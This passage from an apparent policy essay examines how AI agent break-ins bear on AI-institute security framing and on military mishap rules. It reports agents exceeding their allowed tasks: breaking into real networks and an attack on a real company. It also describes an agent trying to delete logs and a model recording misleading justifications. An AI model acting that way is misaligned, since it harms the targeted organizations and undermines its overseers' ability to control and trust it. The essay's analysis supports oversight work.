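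The agencies recommend managing all of this within existing cybersecurity procedures, because AI systems run on ordinary computers and networks. This advice is practical for permissions, monitoring and incident response, but less convincing as a way to address the cause of the misbehavior. A cybersecurity team can prevent an agent from deleting a log, but finding out why training produced an agent that would try to delete it is a different kind of work.

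### The dispute over security framing

Supporters of a security framing expect it to bring official attention, testing discipline and money. The Australian case supports the expectation about attention, since a breach with minor direct effects led to a government review, plans for a regulator and proposals for new criminal laws in less than two months. If the same agent had quietly miscalculated medical spending and misled officials, the response would probably have been slower, even if the error had cost more.

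The evidence on testing is mixed. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, much as a security team looks for traces of an intruder. But its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. It had never tried an exercise that had no permissible solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real.

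The claim about money is unproven for the two institutes because neither government included a budget when it announced the new name. The British government also announced a new team and new partners, but did not say whether they would get extra funds or take resources from other work.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI and often criticizes the industry, start from risk thresholds, the levels of harm a society will tolerate. Engineers of nuclear and defense systems have long had to assess their designs against such thresholds. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and AI safety groups have replaced established methods with poorly defined terms. They also accuse these companies and groups of using an alleged arms race and speculative fears of human extinction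 to justify faster military adoption of AI, with lower standards for both safety and security. They call this "safety revisionism".

On this argument, restoring the word "safety" to an institute's name would achieve little, because people who used that word started the trouble. In its statement on the British renaming, AI Now objected to the new partnership with the defense laboratory partly because the cyber vulnerabilities of the most capable models could themselves threaten national security.

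Supporters and critics could both be right. An institute might get more attention and better tests while armed forces accept AI with failure rates they would not allow in an aircraft. DARPA's GARD program had already set targets that left out ordinary errors.

The replication of the Mythos 5 break-in gives some support to Khlaaf and Myers West's argument. Anthropic reported that newer models misbehaved about 30 percent of the time instead of 80, and called the remaining rate concerning, but was unsure how concerning. With an agreed threshold, an engineer could at least say whether 30 percent was acceptable. But a threshold would not solve everything, because the failure rate in a simulation may differ from the rate in use.

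### What the break-ins mean for military rules

The agents in these cases used language models, worked on computer networks and didn't control weapons, so their failure rates aren't reliable evidence about drones or target classifiers. The problem of classification is more relevant to armed forces, because they also use AI in cyber operations and could have a similar incident.

Suppose a US military AI agent in a hacking exercise enters an allied hospital's real network because of a setup mistake and copies its files. Copying files hurts nobody and damages nothing, so it wouldn't be a mishap under the Pentagon's instruction. The autonomous weapons directive wouldn't apply either, because it excludes cyberspace capabilities. Cybersecurity staff would presumably respond, as they did in Australia, but neither rule would require a safety investigation or an analysis of why the agent went beyond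 the exercise. If the intrusion shut down medical equipment and a patient died, the mishap instruction might apply, and its exemption for enemy action would not.

An armed drone that planned its own mission with a language model would be easier to classify. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because the company shared a name with a fictional one, and a drone might likewise strike the wrong village because two villages share a name. Under the directive, the strike would count as an unintended engagement whatever the cause. Investigators would still have to distrust the model's written reasons, since it might have recorded "target confirmed" only because it was looking for grounds to continue.

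A break-in by an agent could also worsen a crisis. Australia is an American ally and heard about the Medicare breach from the company responsible, yet officials still struggled to classify it. A rival government that found an American agent in a ministry's network would have good reason to suspect an intelligence operation. Anthropic changed its classification because of evidence from complete records and repeated runs of the model, and a rival would have to trust the Americans for both.
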